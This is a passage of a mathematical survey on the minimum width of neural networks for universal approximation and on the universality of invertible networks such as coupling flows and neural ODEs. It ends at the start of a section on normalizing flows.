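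With one output, Hanin and Sellke's bounds coincide, so the minimum width is exactly dx + 1. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* gives the same value for the leaky ReLU, which equals t for positive t and αt for negative t, with a fixed α > 0. In 2019 Jesse Johnson proved the lower bound for every uniformly continuous activation that is a uniform limit of one-to-one functions.

The target |x|² on the unit ball shows why width dx is too small. Suppose the activation is continuous and one-to-one and the weight matrices are invertible. The hidden layers then form a continuous one-to-one map from R^dx into itself, which sends open sets to open sets by Brouwer's invariance of domain. The network's output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so it has no minimum inside the ball. But a network that differs from |x|² by less than 1/2 everywhere on the ball would be below 1/2 at the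 centre and above 1/2 on the boundary, so it would have a minimum inside.

The argument extends to all ReLU networks of width dx. Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU of small enough α, and the weight matrices with sufficiently close invertible ones, changes the output on the ball by an arbitrarily small amount. Every ReLU network of width dx therefore has a sup-norm error of at least 1/2, no better than the constant function 1/2. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) also uses topology to prove the width bound dx + 1 for every continuous monotone activation.

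An invertible map can nevertheless get close to |x|² on average. In the unit disc, a small disc around the centre and a thin wedge from there to the edge form a keyhole shape. A continuous invertible map can unroll the rest of the unit disc into a rectangle, with |x|² as the first coordinate and the angle as the second, and wrap the keyhole around the outside of the rectangle. The first coordinate is then correct except on the keyhole, where the error can be about 1 but the area is as small as we like.

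### Compressing the input to one number

For networks with many outputs, the early bounds place the minimum width somewhere in the wide range from dx + 1 to dx + dy. The upper bound is large because the constructions carry the input and the output side by side. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, avoided this by passing all the information through a single number. They proved that for ReLU networks and the L^p norm over all of R^dx, the minimum width is exactly max{dx + 1, dy}. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the minimum width is 1,001, compared with the earlier upper bound of 2,000.

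Their construction has three parts. An encoder rounds each input coordinate down to a few digits and strings the digits together, so that in decimal notation the input (0.731, 0.284) becomes 0.7328. A memoriser, a lookup table in one variable, replaces this number with a code for the target's value at (0.73, 0.28). A decoder splits that code into the dy outputs. The parts need widths dx + 1, 2 and dy, and since they run one after another, the network's width is the largest of the three.

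The lookup table and the decoder need to be correct at only finitely many inputs, so ReLU networks can compute them exactly at those inputs. They can't compute the encoder exactly because it rounds, and rounding is discontinuous. A ReLU network can round correctly except on thin slabs around the jumps, where it may output the code for an unrelated input. Shrinking the total volume of the slabs makes the L^p error as small as we like, but the largest error may remain large.

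On a compact set, the extra neuron in dx + 1 is unnecessary. Cai proved that the exact minimum width for leaky-ReLU networks in L^p is max{dx, dy, 2}, and Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, extended this to ReLU, softplus and several related activations. Their encoder uses a two-layer ReLU network of width dx that leaves one half-space unchanged and moves every other point of a bounded region onto the half-space's boundary. Repeating this step collapses most of each small cell to a point, one cell at a time, without moving the cells not yet collapsed. A final projection maps these points to distinct numbers. If the cells miss a fraction β of the cube and the targets lie between 0 and 1, the missed part contributes at most β^(1/p) to the L^p error of each output.

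Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, proved that the minimum width in L^p is max{dx, dy}, unless dx = dy = 1, for a much larger class of activations. The class includes every activation that is analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) and not affine, such as the sigmoid, the sine and all non-affine polynomials. They approximate a step function by applying an S-shaped function repeatedly. For example, s(t) = 3t² − 2t³ fixes 0, 1/2 and 1 and pushes the other numbers between 0 and 1 away from 1/2. Six applications take 0.6 to 0.998 and 0.4 to 0.002. The result is still strictly increasing, so different inputs give different outputs. Only inputs very close to 1/2 stay near the middle, and they contribute little to the L^p error.

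Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk (2024), in *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width*, adapted the coding scheme to leaky-ReLU networks. They point out that the network remains universal in L^p even though one of its layers has a single neuron. That layer is the bottleneck of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again.

This result is a misleading guide to real networks. With 100 inputs of 8 bits each, the bottleneck has to carry 800 bits, far more than the 64 bits in a double-precision number. The depth is also unlimited, and for Lipschitz targets it is subject to the curse of dimensionality.

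### A curve that crosses itself

With one input and two outputs, the target is a curve in the plane, with the input acting as time. Park and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of width 2 can approximate every such curve in L^p, but that uniform approximation needs width 3. To show that width 2 is not enough for uniform approximation, they track how ReLU layers fold the plane. A shorter argument starts from a curve shaped like the digit 4, which Li, Duan and colleagues use as an illustration in *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation* (2023).

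The curve follows three straight segments, from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), then to (0, −1), then to (0, 1), each taking a third of the time interval [0, 1]. The first and last segments cross at the origin. As before, we can make the activation one-to-one and the weight matrices invertible with a negligible change to the output. A width-2 network then sends different times to different points, so its curve never crosses itself.

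Suppose such a network stays within less than 1/2 of the target in both coordinates. Let a(s) be its output when the target passes (s, 0) on the first line, and b(u) its output when the target passes (0, u) on the last. For s and u between −1 and 1, the first coordinate of a(s) − b(u) is negative when s = −1 and positive when s = 1, and the second is positive when u = −1 and negative when u = 1. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem, a version of the intermediate value theorem for several variables, implies that both coordinates are zero for some s and u. The network's curve would then pass through the same point twice, which is impossible. Every network of width 2 is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 in some coordinate at some time, however many layers it has. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, use the same theorem to prove a bound for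 more inputs and outputs.

In L^p, the network's curve can avoid the crossing with a quick detour. It follows the first line to just left of the origin, runs up beside the last line, goes over its top end at (0, 1), comes down on the other side and continues along the first line. The last line then fits inside this narrow loop without touching it. If the detour takes a thousandth of the time interval and the curve is exact otherwise, the L^2 error is at most about 0.03, but the largest error is about 1.

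A third neuron removes the obstacle in the sup norm too. In three dimensions, the first line can pass slightly above the last one, and the output layer then discards the height coordinate. Threshold neurons also help, because they allow the network's output to jump. Park and colleagues proved that networks with both ReLU and threshold neurons need only width max{dx + 1, dy} for uniform approximation, which is 2 for curves in the plane. The lower bound of 3 therefore depends on the activation. It holds for continuous activations that are one-to-one or uniform limits of one-to-one functions, a class that includes all continuous monotone activations.

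### Narrow networks as invertible maps

The arguments about |x|² and the crossing curve both treat the hidden layers as an invertible map. In a network of width w, an affine map places the dx inputs in w-dimensional space, the hidden layers map that space to itself, and another affine map produces the dy outputs. When the weight matrices are invertible and the activation is a leaky ReLU, the hidden layers form a homeomorphism. Networks with singular weight matrices are uniform limits of these on any compact set.

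The converse is also true. Hwang (2023), in *Minimum Width for Deep, Narrow MLP*, proves that leaky-ReLU networks of width w can uniformly approximate every diffeomorphism of w-dimensional space with two continuous derivatives. The basic building block adds one neuron's output to the last coordinate and leaves the others alone:

1. Replace some coordinate x_i, other than the last, with a combination b·x + c of all the coordinates except the last. This step is invertible if b_i is not zero.
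2. Apply the leaky ReLU to it, with biases that keep the other coordinates positive and hence unchanged.
3. Add a multiple of the result to the last coordinate.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1. The inverse of a leaky ReLU is again a leaky ReLU, with slope 1/α instead of α for negative numbers.

Repeating this with different weights adds a sum of neurons to the last coordinate. By the theorem for one hidden layer, such sums can approximate any continuous function of the other coordinates. Chains of leaky ReLUs can approximate every continuous increasing function of one variable, including logarithms and exponentials, which turn additions into multiplications. Hwang combines these operations to approximate any smooth invertible change of a single coordinate. A theorem about invertible networks by Takeshi Teshima and co-authors extends this result to general diffeomorphisms.

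Li and colleagues instead approximate the diffeomorphism by the flow of a differential equation and divide time into short steps. Each step changes one coordinate by a small amount, and a few narrow layers can compute that change.

Invertible maps also give a simple explanation of the bound dx + dy. For any continuous target f, the map

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x))

is invertible, because subtracting f(x) undoes it. If y starts at zero, the last dy coordinates end up equal to f(x). The map is a diffeomorphism if f is smooth, and smooth functions can approximate every continuous one.

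L^p approximation needs no extra dimensions. Yann Brenier and Wilfrid Gangbo proved in 2003 that for d ≥ 2, diffeomorphisms of R^d can approximate every continuous map from a compact set to R^d in L^p. Cai's proof for leaky-ReLU networks uses a similar fact about neural ODEs, and Rochau and colleagues give a constructive proof of the theorem itself. They also apply their method to LU-Net, an invertible network that models probability distributions. Density fails in the sup norm. *A Minimal Control Family of Dynamical Systems for Universal Approximation* (Duan and Cai, 2023) gives the counterexample (x₁² + x₂², 0), whose first coordinate is again |x|².

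### How much width uniform approximation needs

Hwang and Li et al. both reduce the minimum width of leaky-ReLU networks in the sup norm to a purely topological question. This width is the smallest w for which every continuous map from the dx-dimensional cube to R^dy is a uniform limit of projections of smooth embeddings of the cube in R^w. An embedding places a copy of the cube in R^w without letting it touch itself.

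Hassler Whitney proved that any continuous map from the cube to a space of at least 2dx + 1 dimensions becomes an embedding after an arbitrarily small change. In three-dimensional space, for example, such a change can always separate two curves that cross. The minimum width for the leaky ReLU is therefore at most max{2dx + 1, dy}. Hwang's bound is one larger for the ReLU and two larger for general activations.

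In fewer dimensions, some crossings are stable. For example, a curve that passes through a surface in ordinary space still does so after any small change. Kim and colleagues generalise the crossing lines to a dx-dimensional sheet that meets a sheet of dimension dy − dx at one point. They can do this when dx < dy ≤ 2dx, and they use it to prove that the minimum width for uniform approximation is then at least dy + 1. When dy = 2dx, the upper and lower bounds for the leaky ReLU are both 2dx + 1.

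The general formula is still unknown. Li and colleagues published one, max{dx + 1, dy}, with 1 added if dy = dx + 1. For two inputs and four outputs it gives 4, but the bound of Kim and colleagues requires at least 5. After Hwang, Namjun Kim and Sejun Park wrote to them in September 2023, Li and colleagues withdrew the formula. They then proposed adding 1 for every dy from dx + 1 to 2dx. The revised formula relied on a claim from control theory that turned out to need further assumptions, so they withdrew it too and now describe the question as open.

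For two inputs and two outputs, both formulas give 3, but Hwang proved that the minimum is 4. Squaring a complex number z, which is a map from the plane to itself, shows why one extra dimension may not be enough. Since z and −z have the same square, a third coordinate h would have to differ between them, so h(z) − h(−z) could never be zero on the unit circle. But this difference changes sign as z moves halfway round the circle, so it is zero for some z, and that z collides with −z. With two extra dimensions, the network can keep a copy of z. Hwang uses winding numbers to prove that, for some maps from the square to the plane, small errors cannot remove such a collision.

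For leaky-ReLU networks on a compact set, these results give the following minimum widths:

| Inputs dx | Outputs dy | L^p | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 to 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The two norms require the same minimum width whenever dy is at least 2dx + 1, because the output space then has enough dimensions to avoid every crossing. The difference can be largest when there are about as many outputs as inputs. With ten inputs and ten outputs, uniform approximation needs at least one and at most ten more neurons per layer than L^p approximation.

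Yang and colleagues extended the bound max{2dx + 1, dy} to ELU and SELU, ReLU variants that follow an exponential curve for negative inputs, and proved that it is exact when dy = 2dx. *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks* (Zhou, Zhou and Yang, 2026) studies residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Each correction uses a single neuron, and the block width is the number of coordinates passed from block to block. The minimum block width in L^p is exactly max{dx, dy}, even when dx = dy = 1. A single ReLU block can compute x − 2max(0, x) = −|x|, which is not monotone. Since the blocks need not be one-to-one, the crossing argument does not carry over directly. For dy ≤ 2dx, the published bounds do not settle whether uniform approximation needs a larger block width.

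The table lists the main bounds in order of publication. "Injective limits" stands for continuous activations that are uniform limits of continuous one-to-one functions.

| Year | Norm and inputs | Activation | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | L^1, all of R^dx, dy = 1 | ReLU | dx + 1 to dx + 4 | Lu and co-authors |
| 2017 | Uniform, compact | ReLU | dx + 1 to dx + dy | Hanin and Sellke |
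| 2019 | Uniform, compact, dy = 1 | Injective limits, uniformly continuous | At least dx + 1 | Johnson |
| 2020 | Uniform, compact | Continuous, non-polynomial, nonzero derivative somewhere | At most dx + dy + 1 | Kidger and Lyons |
| 2020 | L^p, all of R^dx | ReLU | max{dx + 1, dy} | Park and colleagues |
| 2020 | Uniform, compact | ReLU and threshold | max{dx + 1, dy} | Park and colleagues |
| 2022 | L^p, compact | Leaky ReLU | max{dx, dy, 2} | Cai |
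| 2023 | L^p, compact | ReLU, softplus, ELU | max{dx, dy, 2} | Kim and colleagues |
| 2023 | Uniform, compact, dx < dy ≤ 2dx | Injective limits | At least dy + 1 | Kim and colleagues |
| 2023 | Uniform, compact | Leaky ReLU | At most max{2dx + 1, dy} | Hwang |
| 2023 | Uniform, compact, dx = dy = 2 | ReLU, leaky ReLU | 4 | Hwang |
| 2024 | Uniform, compact, dx ≥ dy | Monotone, Lipschitz | At least dx + 1 | Rochau and colleagues |
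| 2025 | L^p, compact, dx or dy at least 2 | Analytic, not affine | max{dx, dy} | Shin and colleagues |
| 2025 | Uniform, compact | ELU, SELU | At most max{2dx + 1, dy} | Yang and colleagues |
| 2026 | L^p, compact | Residual blocks with ReLU or leaky ReLU | max{dx, dy} | Zhou and colleagues |
| 2026 | Uniform, compact | Residual blocks with ReLU or leaky ReLU | At most min{dx + dy, max{2dx + 1, dy}} | Zhou and colleagues |

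## Invertible networks as approximators of functions, 2018 to 2026

A leaky-ReLU network of constant width is invertible if all its weight matrices are. Other architectures are invertible whatever their weights. Both kinds map d numbers to d numbers, and the input can be computed from the output. Invertibility is useful for inferring causes from measurements and for extracting features without losing information. It also allows a network to turn a simple probability distribution into a complicated one whose density is still computable.

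Laurent Dinh and co-authors introduced one of the standard designs, the affine coupling flow. Each layer splits the input into its first k coordinates, a, and the others, b, and computes

(a, b) → (a, b × exp(s(a)) + t(a)),

with the multiplication done coordinate by coordinate. The functions s and t are ordinary feedforward networks and need not be invertible. Since a passes through unchanged, one can recompute s(a) and t(a) from the output and recover b by subtracting t(a) and multiplying by exp(−s(a)). Permutations or other invertible affine maps between the layers give every coordinate a chance to change. The design needs at least two coordinates.

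In 2018 Ricky Chen and co-authors proposed the neural ODE, which treats the input x as the starting point of a differential equation,

z(0) = x, dz/dt = f(z),

and outputs z(1). The vector field f is a network with a finite Lipschitz constant, so exactly one solution passes through each point. Solving the equation backwards from z(1) recovers x.

Both designs restrict the network's form to make it invertible. For a fixed a, a coupling layer can only scale and shift b, so it cannot transform b nonlinearly. In a neural ODE, the trajectories of two different inputs can never pass through the same point at the same time.

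### Composition without addition

The classical density proofs do not apply to these networks because they rely on sums or products of functions, and the sum or product of two invertible maps need not be invertible. For example, x and −x are both invertible, but their sum is zero everywhere. Composition, unlike addition and multiplication, always preserves invertibility, so a proof has to break the target into a chain of simpler maps instead of a sum.

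In 2020, Han Zhang and co-authors gave a counterexample showing that a plain neural ODE cannot model some invertible functions. To produce the reflection x → −x on the line, for example, it would have to carry 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, so the two paths would have to meet on the way. Distinct solutions of the ODE cannot meet, so a neural ODE with one input is an increasing function, and every increasing function differs from −x by at least 1 at one end of [−1,1].

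With two inputs, the paths can go round each other, but the reflection (x, y) → (−x, y) is still impossible to approximate uniformly. The reflection sends the unit circle once around the origin in the reverse direction, and so does any continuous map within less than 1 of it. The solution map of a differential equation cannot do this because it preserves orientation. We can still approximate the reflection in L^p by cutting the disc into thin horizontal bands and turning each one by 180 degrees about its own centre, which puts every point in a band close to its mirror image. The error can be large only in the narrow gaps between the bands, and we can make their area as small as we like.

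An affine map after the neural ODE also removes this obstacle, because the affine map can do the reflecting.

### From diffeomorphisms to one coordinate

*Coupling-Based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) proved that compositions of affine couplings and invertible affine maps are L^p-universal for diffeomorphisms with two continuous derivatives. The result holds even if the couplings' functions s and t are ReLU networks and each coupling layer changes only one coordinate.

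The first half of their proof reduces the problem to targets that change only one coordinate. It has four steps:

1. On a given compact set, the target equals an affine map applied after a diffeomorphism h that moves nothing outside some bounded region.
2. h is a composition of finitely many flows, meaning solution maps of differential equations.
3. Running a flow for time 1 is the same as running it n times for time 1/n. When n is large, each short run is close to the identity, and so are its first derivatives.
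4. A map this close to the identity can be carried out one coordinate at a time.

Step 2 uses a theorem by Michael Herman, William Thurston, David Epstein and John Mather. It implies that the group of these diffeomorphisms h is simple, meaning that its only normal subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. Compositions of flows form a normal subgroup, because a change of coordinates turns a flow into another flow. Some flows are not the identity, so this subgroup must be the whole group.

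Suppose g(x, y) = (g₁, g₂) is a map of the plane close to the identity. Step 4 first replaces y with v = g₂(x, y) and keeps x. Since g₂ increases with y, the pair (x, v) still determines y, so step 4 can then replace x with g₁. A rotation by 90 degrees, (x, y) → (−y, x), is too far from the identity for this, because its second coordinate is x and the first replacement would erase y. Two rotations by 45 degrees avoid the problem, since each can replace y with v = (x + y)/√2 and then x with √2x − v.

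Lyu, Chen and colleagues found a shorter proof in *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphism* (2022) that does not need the theorem about simple groups. They join h to the identity by a continuous path of diffeomorphisms and cut the path into short pieces. If the shortest such path has length ℓ, about d(d − 1)ℓ one-coordinate maps are enough. The length ℓ is hard to compute, but it is at least the distance from h to the identity, measured with first derivatives included.

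The reduction to one-coordinate maps is the same for the L^p and sup norms. Under mild conditions on the layers, a family of invertible networks that can approximate all one-coordinate maps can also approximate all diffeomorphisms with two continuous derivatives. The second half of the proof differs between the two norms.

### Slice, stagger, transform

An example target is the map (x, y) → (x, u(x, y)) on the unit square, where u increases with y. An affine coupling layer can first make u(x, 0) = 0 and u(x, 1) = 1 for every x. The remaining layers must then transform y nonlinearly, in a way that depends on x, although each layer can only stretch and shift it.

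Affine couplings can bend the y-axis if they do so in the same way for every x. To replace y with v(y), where v is smooth with a positive derivative, Teshima and colleagues use x as scratch space. With a small δ > 0, the steps are:

1. Multiply x by v′(y).
2. Add (v(y) − y)/δ to x.
3. Add δx to y.
4. Subtract (y − v⁻¹(y))/δ from x.

Each step is an affine coupling or a linear map, and together they give a uniform approximation. After step 3, y has become v(y) with an error of order δ, and step 4 restores x with an error of the same order.

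To make the bending depend on x, the construction cuts the square into n vertical slices and lifts slice k by k units, so that no two slices have the same range of heights. A single function v can then bend each slice differently. At heights between k and k + 1, it applies the bending that the target prescribes at x = k/n. The last step lowers the slices back down. With d inputs there are n^(d−1) columns instead of n slices, which is a billion for d = 10 and n = 10.

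For example, let u(x, y) = y + ½xy(1 − y) and n = 10. If the cuts were perfectly sharp, the error would be at most 0.0125, because the bending changes by at most that much across a slice. But lifting by a whole number of units requires a function t that jumps, and a continuous network can only replace each jump with a steep ramp. Halfway up the ramp at x = 0.9, the network lifts an input with y = ½ by 8.5, to height 9. This is the border between two slices' ranges, where v changes nothing, so the lowering returns the input to ½, while the target value is about 0.61. The error is about 0.11 however narrow the ramp is, and using more slices only adds more ramps.

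These errors hardly matter in L^p. Nine ramps of width 0.00001 cover less than 0.01% of the square and contribute at most about 0.001 to the L^2 error.

The ramps also amplify errors from the other steps. The bending step shifts x slightly, and on a ramp of width 0.00001 a shift of 0.000001 changes the lowering by a tenth of a unit. One therefore has to choose the ramps first and then make the bending step accurate enough for them.

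Any architecture that contains affine couplings as a special case is also L^p-universal. Teshima and colleagues list several, but warn that the theorem may not apply directly to Glow, an image model, because its layers are convolutions. They also show that permutations between the coupling layers achieve as much as general invertible affine maps, so they attribute the reported difference in performance between Glow, which learns its linear maps, and the earlier Real NVP mainly to efficiency.

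### When L^p closeness survives composition

The proof replaces each map in a long chain with a network that approximates it. In the sup norm, the composed networks stay close to the composed maps. If G₁ is uniformly close to F₁, G₂ is uniformly close to F₂, and F₂ is continuous, then G₂∘G₁ is close to F₂∘F₁, because F₂ turns a small error in its input into a small error in its output, and G₂ is accurate wherever G₁ sends a point.

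A small L^p error in G₂ can become large after composition, because G₁ can send many inputs to the small region where G₂ is inaccurate. On the square [−1,1]², let F₁ and G₁ both be the map (x, y) → (x/1000, y), so that the first approximation is exact. Let F₂ be the identity and G₂(x, y) = (x, y + T(x)), where T is a tent function of height 1 and half-width 0.001 centred at 0. The L^1 error of G₂ is only 0.002. But G₁ sends every input into the strip |x| ≤ 0.001, where the tent lies, so the composition has an L^1 error of 2. The error grows by a factor of 1,000, the same factor by which G₁ shrinks areas. In general, if G₁ shrinks volumes by a factor of at most C, the L^p error of G₂ grows by a factor of at most C^(1/p).

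G₁ can also have a very large error on a very small set, and F₂ can amplify that error. A spike of height H and width 1/H² has an L^1 norm of 1/H, which is small when H is large. If F₂ cubes its input, the spike's height becomes H³ and its L^1 norm becomes H.

Teshima and colleagues rule out both dangers by requiring that all the maps be piecewise diffeomorphisms, so that G₁ shrinks volumes by a bounded factor on any bounded region, and that the F's grow at most linearly. The F's may have jumps, as the staggering step does, because few inputs land near a jump. One has to choose G₁ first and then make G₂ accurate enough to compensate for the shrinking. Affine couplings with ReLU networks for s and t meet these conditions, as do the maps in the slicing construction.

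### The fold

The L^p theorem extends to targets that are not invertible. Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues (2022), in *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks*, proved that networks built from affine couplings can approximate every continuous map from an open subset of R^d to R^d in L^p on compact sets, for d ≥ 2 and finite p. Brenier and Gangbo had proved in 2003 that diffeomorphisms are dense in this sense, and the 2022 result establishes the same property for a specific architecture.

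The fold (x, y) → (|x|, y) lays the left half of the square [−1,1]² on top of the right half. An invertible map can come close to it on average. One such map splits the square into 100 horizontal bands with very thin gaps between them. It squeezes each band to half its thickness and bends it at x = 0 like a hairpin, so that its left half lies above its right half. Each point of a band then ends up within about 0.02 of where the fold sends it. The gaps have to stretch around the tips of the hairpins, so the error there can be about 1, but their total area can be arbitrarily small.

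No continuous one-to-one map g approximates the fold in sup norm with an error below 1/2. The proof counts how often a closed curve winds around the point c = (½, 0). The fold leaves the boundary of the right half of the square where it is, and this curve winds once around c at a distance of at least 1/2. If g is within less than 1/2 of the fold everywhere, we can move each point of the curve in a straight line to its image under g without touching c, so the image curve also winds once around c. As we shrink the boundary to a point within the right half, its image under g also shrinks to a point and stops winding around c, which is possible only if it passes through c. So g sends some point inside the right half to c.

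The fold sends the boundary of the left half around c once in the opposite direction. By the same argument, g also sends a point inside the left half to c, so g is not one-to-one.

The bound of 1/2 is the best possible. The invertible map (x, y) → (½ + 0.001x, y) has a maximum error of 0.501. Uniform theorems for invertible networks therefore have to restrict the target functions, and the published ones cover diffeomorphisms.

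### Architectures with uniform guarantees

For neural ODEs, the reduction to flows does most of the work. Every diffeomorphism in the class is, on a compact set, a chain of flows followed by an affine map, and a neural ODE is itself a flow. It remains to approximate the vector field V of each flow by a network f. If f is within ε of V everywhere along the way and V has Lipschitz constant L, the two solutions differ at time 1 by at most

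ε(e^L − 1)/L.

For L = 3 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.0064. In *Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020), Teshima, Tojo and colleagues used this idea to prove that neural ODEs with one final affine map are sup-universal for diffeomorphisms with two continuous derivatives. Qianxiao Li, Ting Lin and Zuowei Shen had already shown that neural ODEs can approximate all continuous maps, but only in L^p.

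Ishikawa and colleagues extended the uniform theorem to derivatives. If the networks f can approximate vector fields and their derivatives up to order r, the neural ODEs can approximate diffeomorphisms and their derivatives up to the same order.

The vector fields can be as simple as those of Duan and Cai, who use only affine fields and the field that applies the ReLU to each coordinate. On the line, the equation dx/dt = max(0, x) multiplies positive numbers by e^t and leaves negative numbers unchanged, so its flow is a leaky ReLU up to scaling. Compositions of these flows are therefore leaky-ReLU networks of width d, like those in Hwang's theorem, and for d ≥ 2 they can uniformly approximate every orientation-preserving diffeomorphism. They cannot do this for d = 1, because each flow is increasing and convex, and compositions of such functions are convex. When d ≥ 2, a 180-degree rotation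 can reverse the signs of two coordinates and so produce concave bends.

Sum-of-squares flows reach the sup norm by a different route. Their layers are not affine in the coordinate that they change. Writing x′ for the first d − 1 coordinates, a layer that changes only the last coordinate replaces it with

c(x′) + ∫ (q₁(x′, u)² + … + q_B(x′, u)²) du, with u running from 0 to x_d.

Each q is a polynomial in u whose coefficients are networks in x′. The integrand is a sum of squares, so the result increases with x_d.

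A single layer of this kind can approximate any smooth one-coordinate map without slices. Let η be the target's derivative with respect to x_d, which is positive, and let π be a polynomial within δ of √η. Integrating π² gives an approximation whose error on [−R, R]^d is at most Rδ(2M + δ), where M is the largest value of √η. For R = M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02. Networks then replace the coefficients.

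Priyank Jaini and co-authors introduced these flows in 2019 and sketched a proof of a weaker property, universality for distributions. Teshima and colleagues considered the sketch incomplete because it did not show that the coefficients could vary continuously with x′. They proved that the flows are sup-universal for diffeomorphisms, and Ishikawa and colleagues extended the result to derivatives. Deep sigmoidal flows, which transform the changed coordinate with a sum of sigmoids, are also sup-universal.

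### Are affine couplings sup-universal?

Teshima and colleagues left open whether affine couplings can also approximate diffeomorphisms uniformly, but conjectured that they cannot. The slices get around a coupling layer's uniform treatment of the changed coordinate, but the cuts between them cause large errors, so they suspected the difficulty is intrinsic. The answer matters for uses such as Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system is stable and must be right at every state.

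Lyu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding one coordinate that starts at zero. For a one-coordinate map that replaces x_d with τ(x′, x_d), the steps are

(x′, x_d, 0) → (x′, x_d, τ) → (x′, τ, x_d) → (x′, τ, 0).

The first step is a coupling that writes τ into the new coordinate, and the second is a swap. The third subtracts x_d, which a coupling can compute from x′ and τ because τ increases with x_d. The construction has no discontinuities, so it approximates the target and its derivatives, up to any order for which they exist.

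The extra coordinate makes both inverting the network and calculating the density harder. With approximate layers, this coordinate ends up close to zero instead of exactly zero, so someone who has only the d outputs that matter does not know the full output needed for inversion. Lyu and colleagues suggest training further coupling layers that push the extra coordinate towards zero.

They tested the padded design on a map that twists the unit disc, rotating points near the centre by up to 90 degrees and leaving points on the rim fixed. Six coupling layers, trained on 30,000 examples, reproduced the map and its first derivatives well, except near the rim, where the map is not differentiable.

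A theorem from complex analysis suggests that the conjecture is false and that the extra coordinate is unnecessary. Forstnerič and Kutzschebauch (2021), in *The First Thirty Years of Andersén-Lempert Theory*, define a shear as a map of the form

(z′, z_n) → (z′, e^(f(z′)) z_n + g(z′)),

or the same map after a linear change of coordinates. This is an affine coupling with complex numbers. Erik Andersén and László Lempert proved in 1992 that, in two or more complex dimensions, compositions of shears can approximate every invertible holomorphic map of the space to itself, uniformly on compact sets.

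Their proof writes every polynomial vector field as a sum of special fields. In Kutzschebauch (2018), in *Flexibility Properties in Complex Analysis and Affine Algebraic Geometry*, these appear in two forms, again up to linear changes of coordinates. One moves the last coordinate at speed p(z′) and the other at speed p(z′)z_n, where p is a polynomial. The real versions have the flows

x_d → x_d + t p(x′) and x_d → x_d exp(t p(x′)),

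and both are affine couplings.

Applying this to real networks requires the same decomposition over the real numbers, which a short calculation provides. Let V be a polynomial vector field on R^d with d ≥ 2. Its divergence is a polynomial, and every polynomial is a sum of terms cλ^k, where each λ is a linear function. For each term, choose a direction v along which λ is constant and a linear function μ that increases at rate 1 along v. The field cλ^kμv is of the second form and has divergence cλ^k. Subtracting all these fields from V leaves a polynomial field with zero divergence.

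Such a field is a sum of fields whose only components are ∂A/∂x_j in direction i and −∂A/∂x_i in direction j, where A is a polynomial. We can also write A as a sum of powers of linear functions. If A = λ^k, where λ is linear, the field moves points at a speed proportional to λ^(k−1) in a direction along which λ is constant, so it is of the first form.

In the plane, take the field (0, xy²), which moves only y, at a speed that is curved in y and depends on x. This is the kind of motion for which Teshima and colleagues needed slices. It is the sum of four special fields:

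(0, xy²) = ⅙(x + y)²(x − 2y)·(1, −1) − ⅙(x − y)²(x + 2y)·(1, 1) + ⅓x³·(0, 1) + ⅔y³·(1, 0).

The first map keeps x + y constant and multiplies x − 2y by exp(t(x + y)²/2). The second keeps x − y constant and multiplies x + 2y by exp(−t(x − y)²/2). The third adds tx³/3 to y, and the fourth adds 2ty³/3 to x. Each map moves x, y or both in ways the target does not, but these unwanted motions nearly cancel when t is small.

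Running the true field for time 1 takes the point (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.5, 0.67). Running the four flows in turn for time 1 takes it to about (0.53, 0.61), and two rounds of length 1/2 take it to about (0.52, 0.64). With m rounds of length 1/m, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

The inference that affine couplings are sup-universal for diffeomorphisms then has five steps:

1. By the reduction of Ishikawa and colleagues, it is enough to approximate the flow of a smooth vector field that vanishes outside a bounded region.
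2. A polynomial field approximates this field uniformly on a larger bounded region, so their flows stay close up to time 1.
3. The polynomial field is a finite sum of fields whose flows are affine couplings, up to linear changes of coordinates.
4. Many short rounds of those flows approximate the flow of the sum, uniformly on compact sets.
5. Networks s and t approximate the polynomials in each coupling, and uniform approximation survives composition.

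Step 4 resembles a theorem of Duan and Cai for sums of fields, but their theorem assumes that every field has a finite Lipschitz constant, and fields of the second form generally do not. Step 4 still holds because the flows of these fields have explicit formulas valid for all time, and with enough rounds the approximate paths stay in a bounded region where the fields are Lipschitz.

If these steps are right, affine couplings can approximate every continuous map on average and can approximate diffeomorphisms uniformly, but they cannot uniformly approximate the fold. The construction does not give a practical network, because the polynomial in step 2 may need a high degree and therefore many special fields, each of which requires a coupling layer in every round.

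## Invertible networks as approximators of probability distributions, 2018 to 2026

An invertible network can generate images by drawing random noise z and computing an image x = g(z). Such a network is called a normalizing flow. The images only need to have the right distribution, so it doesn't matter which noise produces which image. This makes the task easier than approximating a particular map, but how much easier depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions.

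If the noise has density q, and g is smooth with a smooth inverse, the output has density

p(x) = q(z)/|det Dg(z)|, where z = g⁻¹(x).

Dg(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g stretches small volumes near z. Stretching spreads the same probability over more volume, so the density falls by that factor. For example, the map

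(z₁, z₂) → (√z₁, z₂√z₁)

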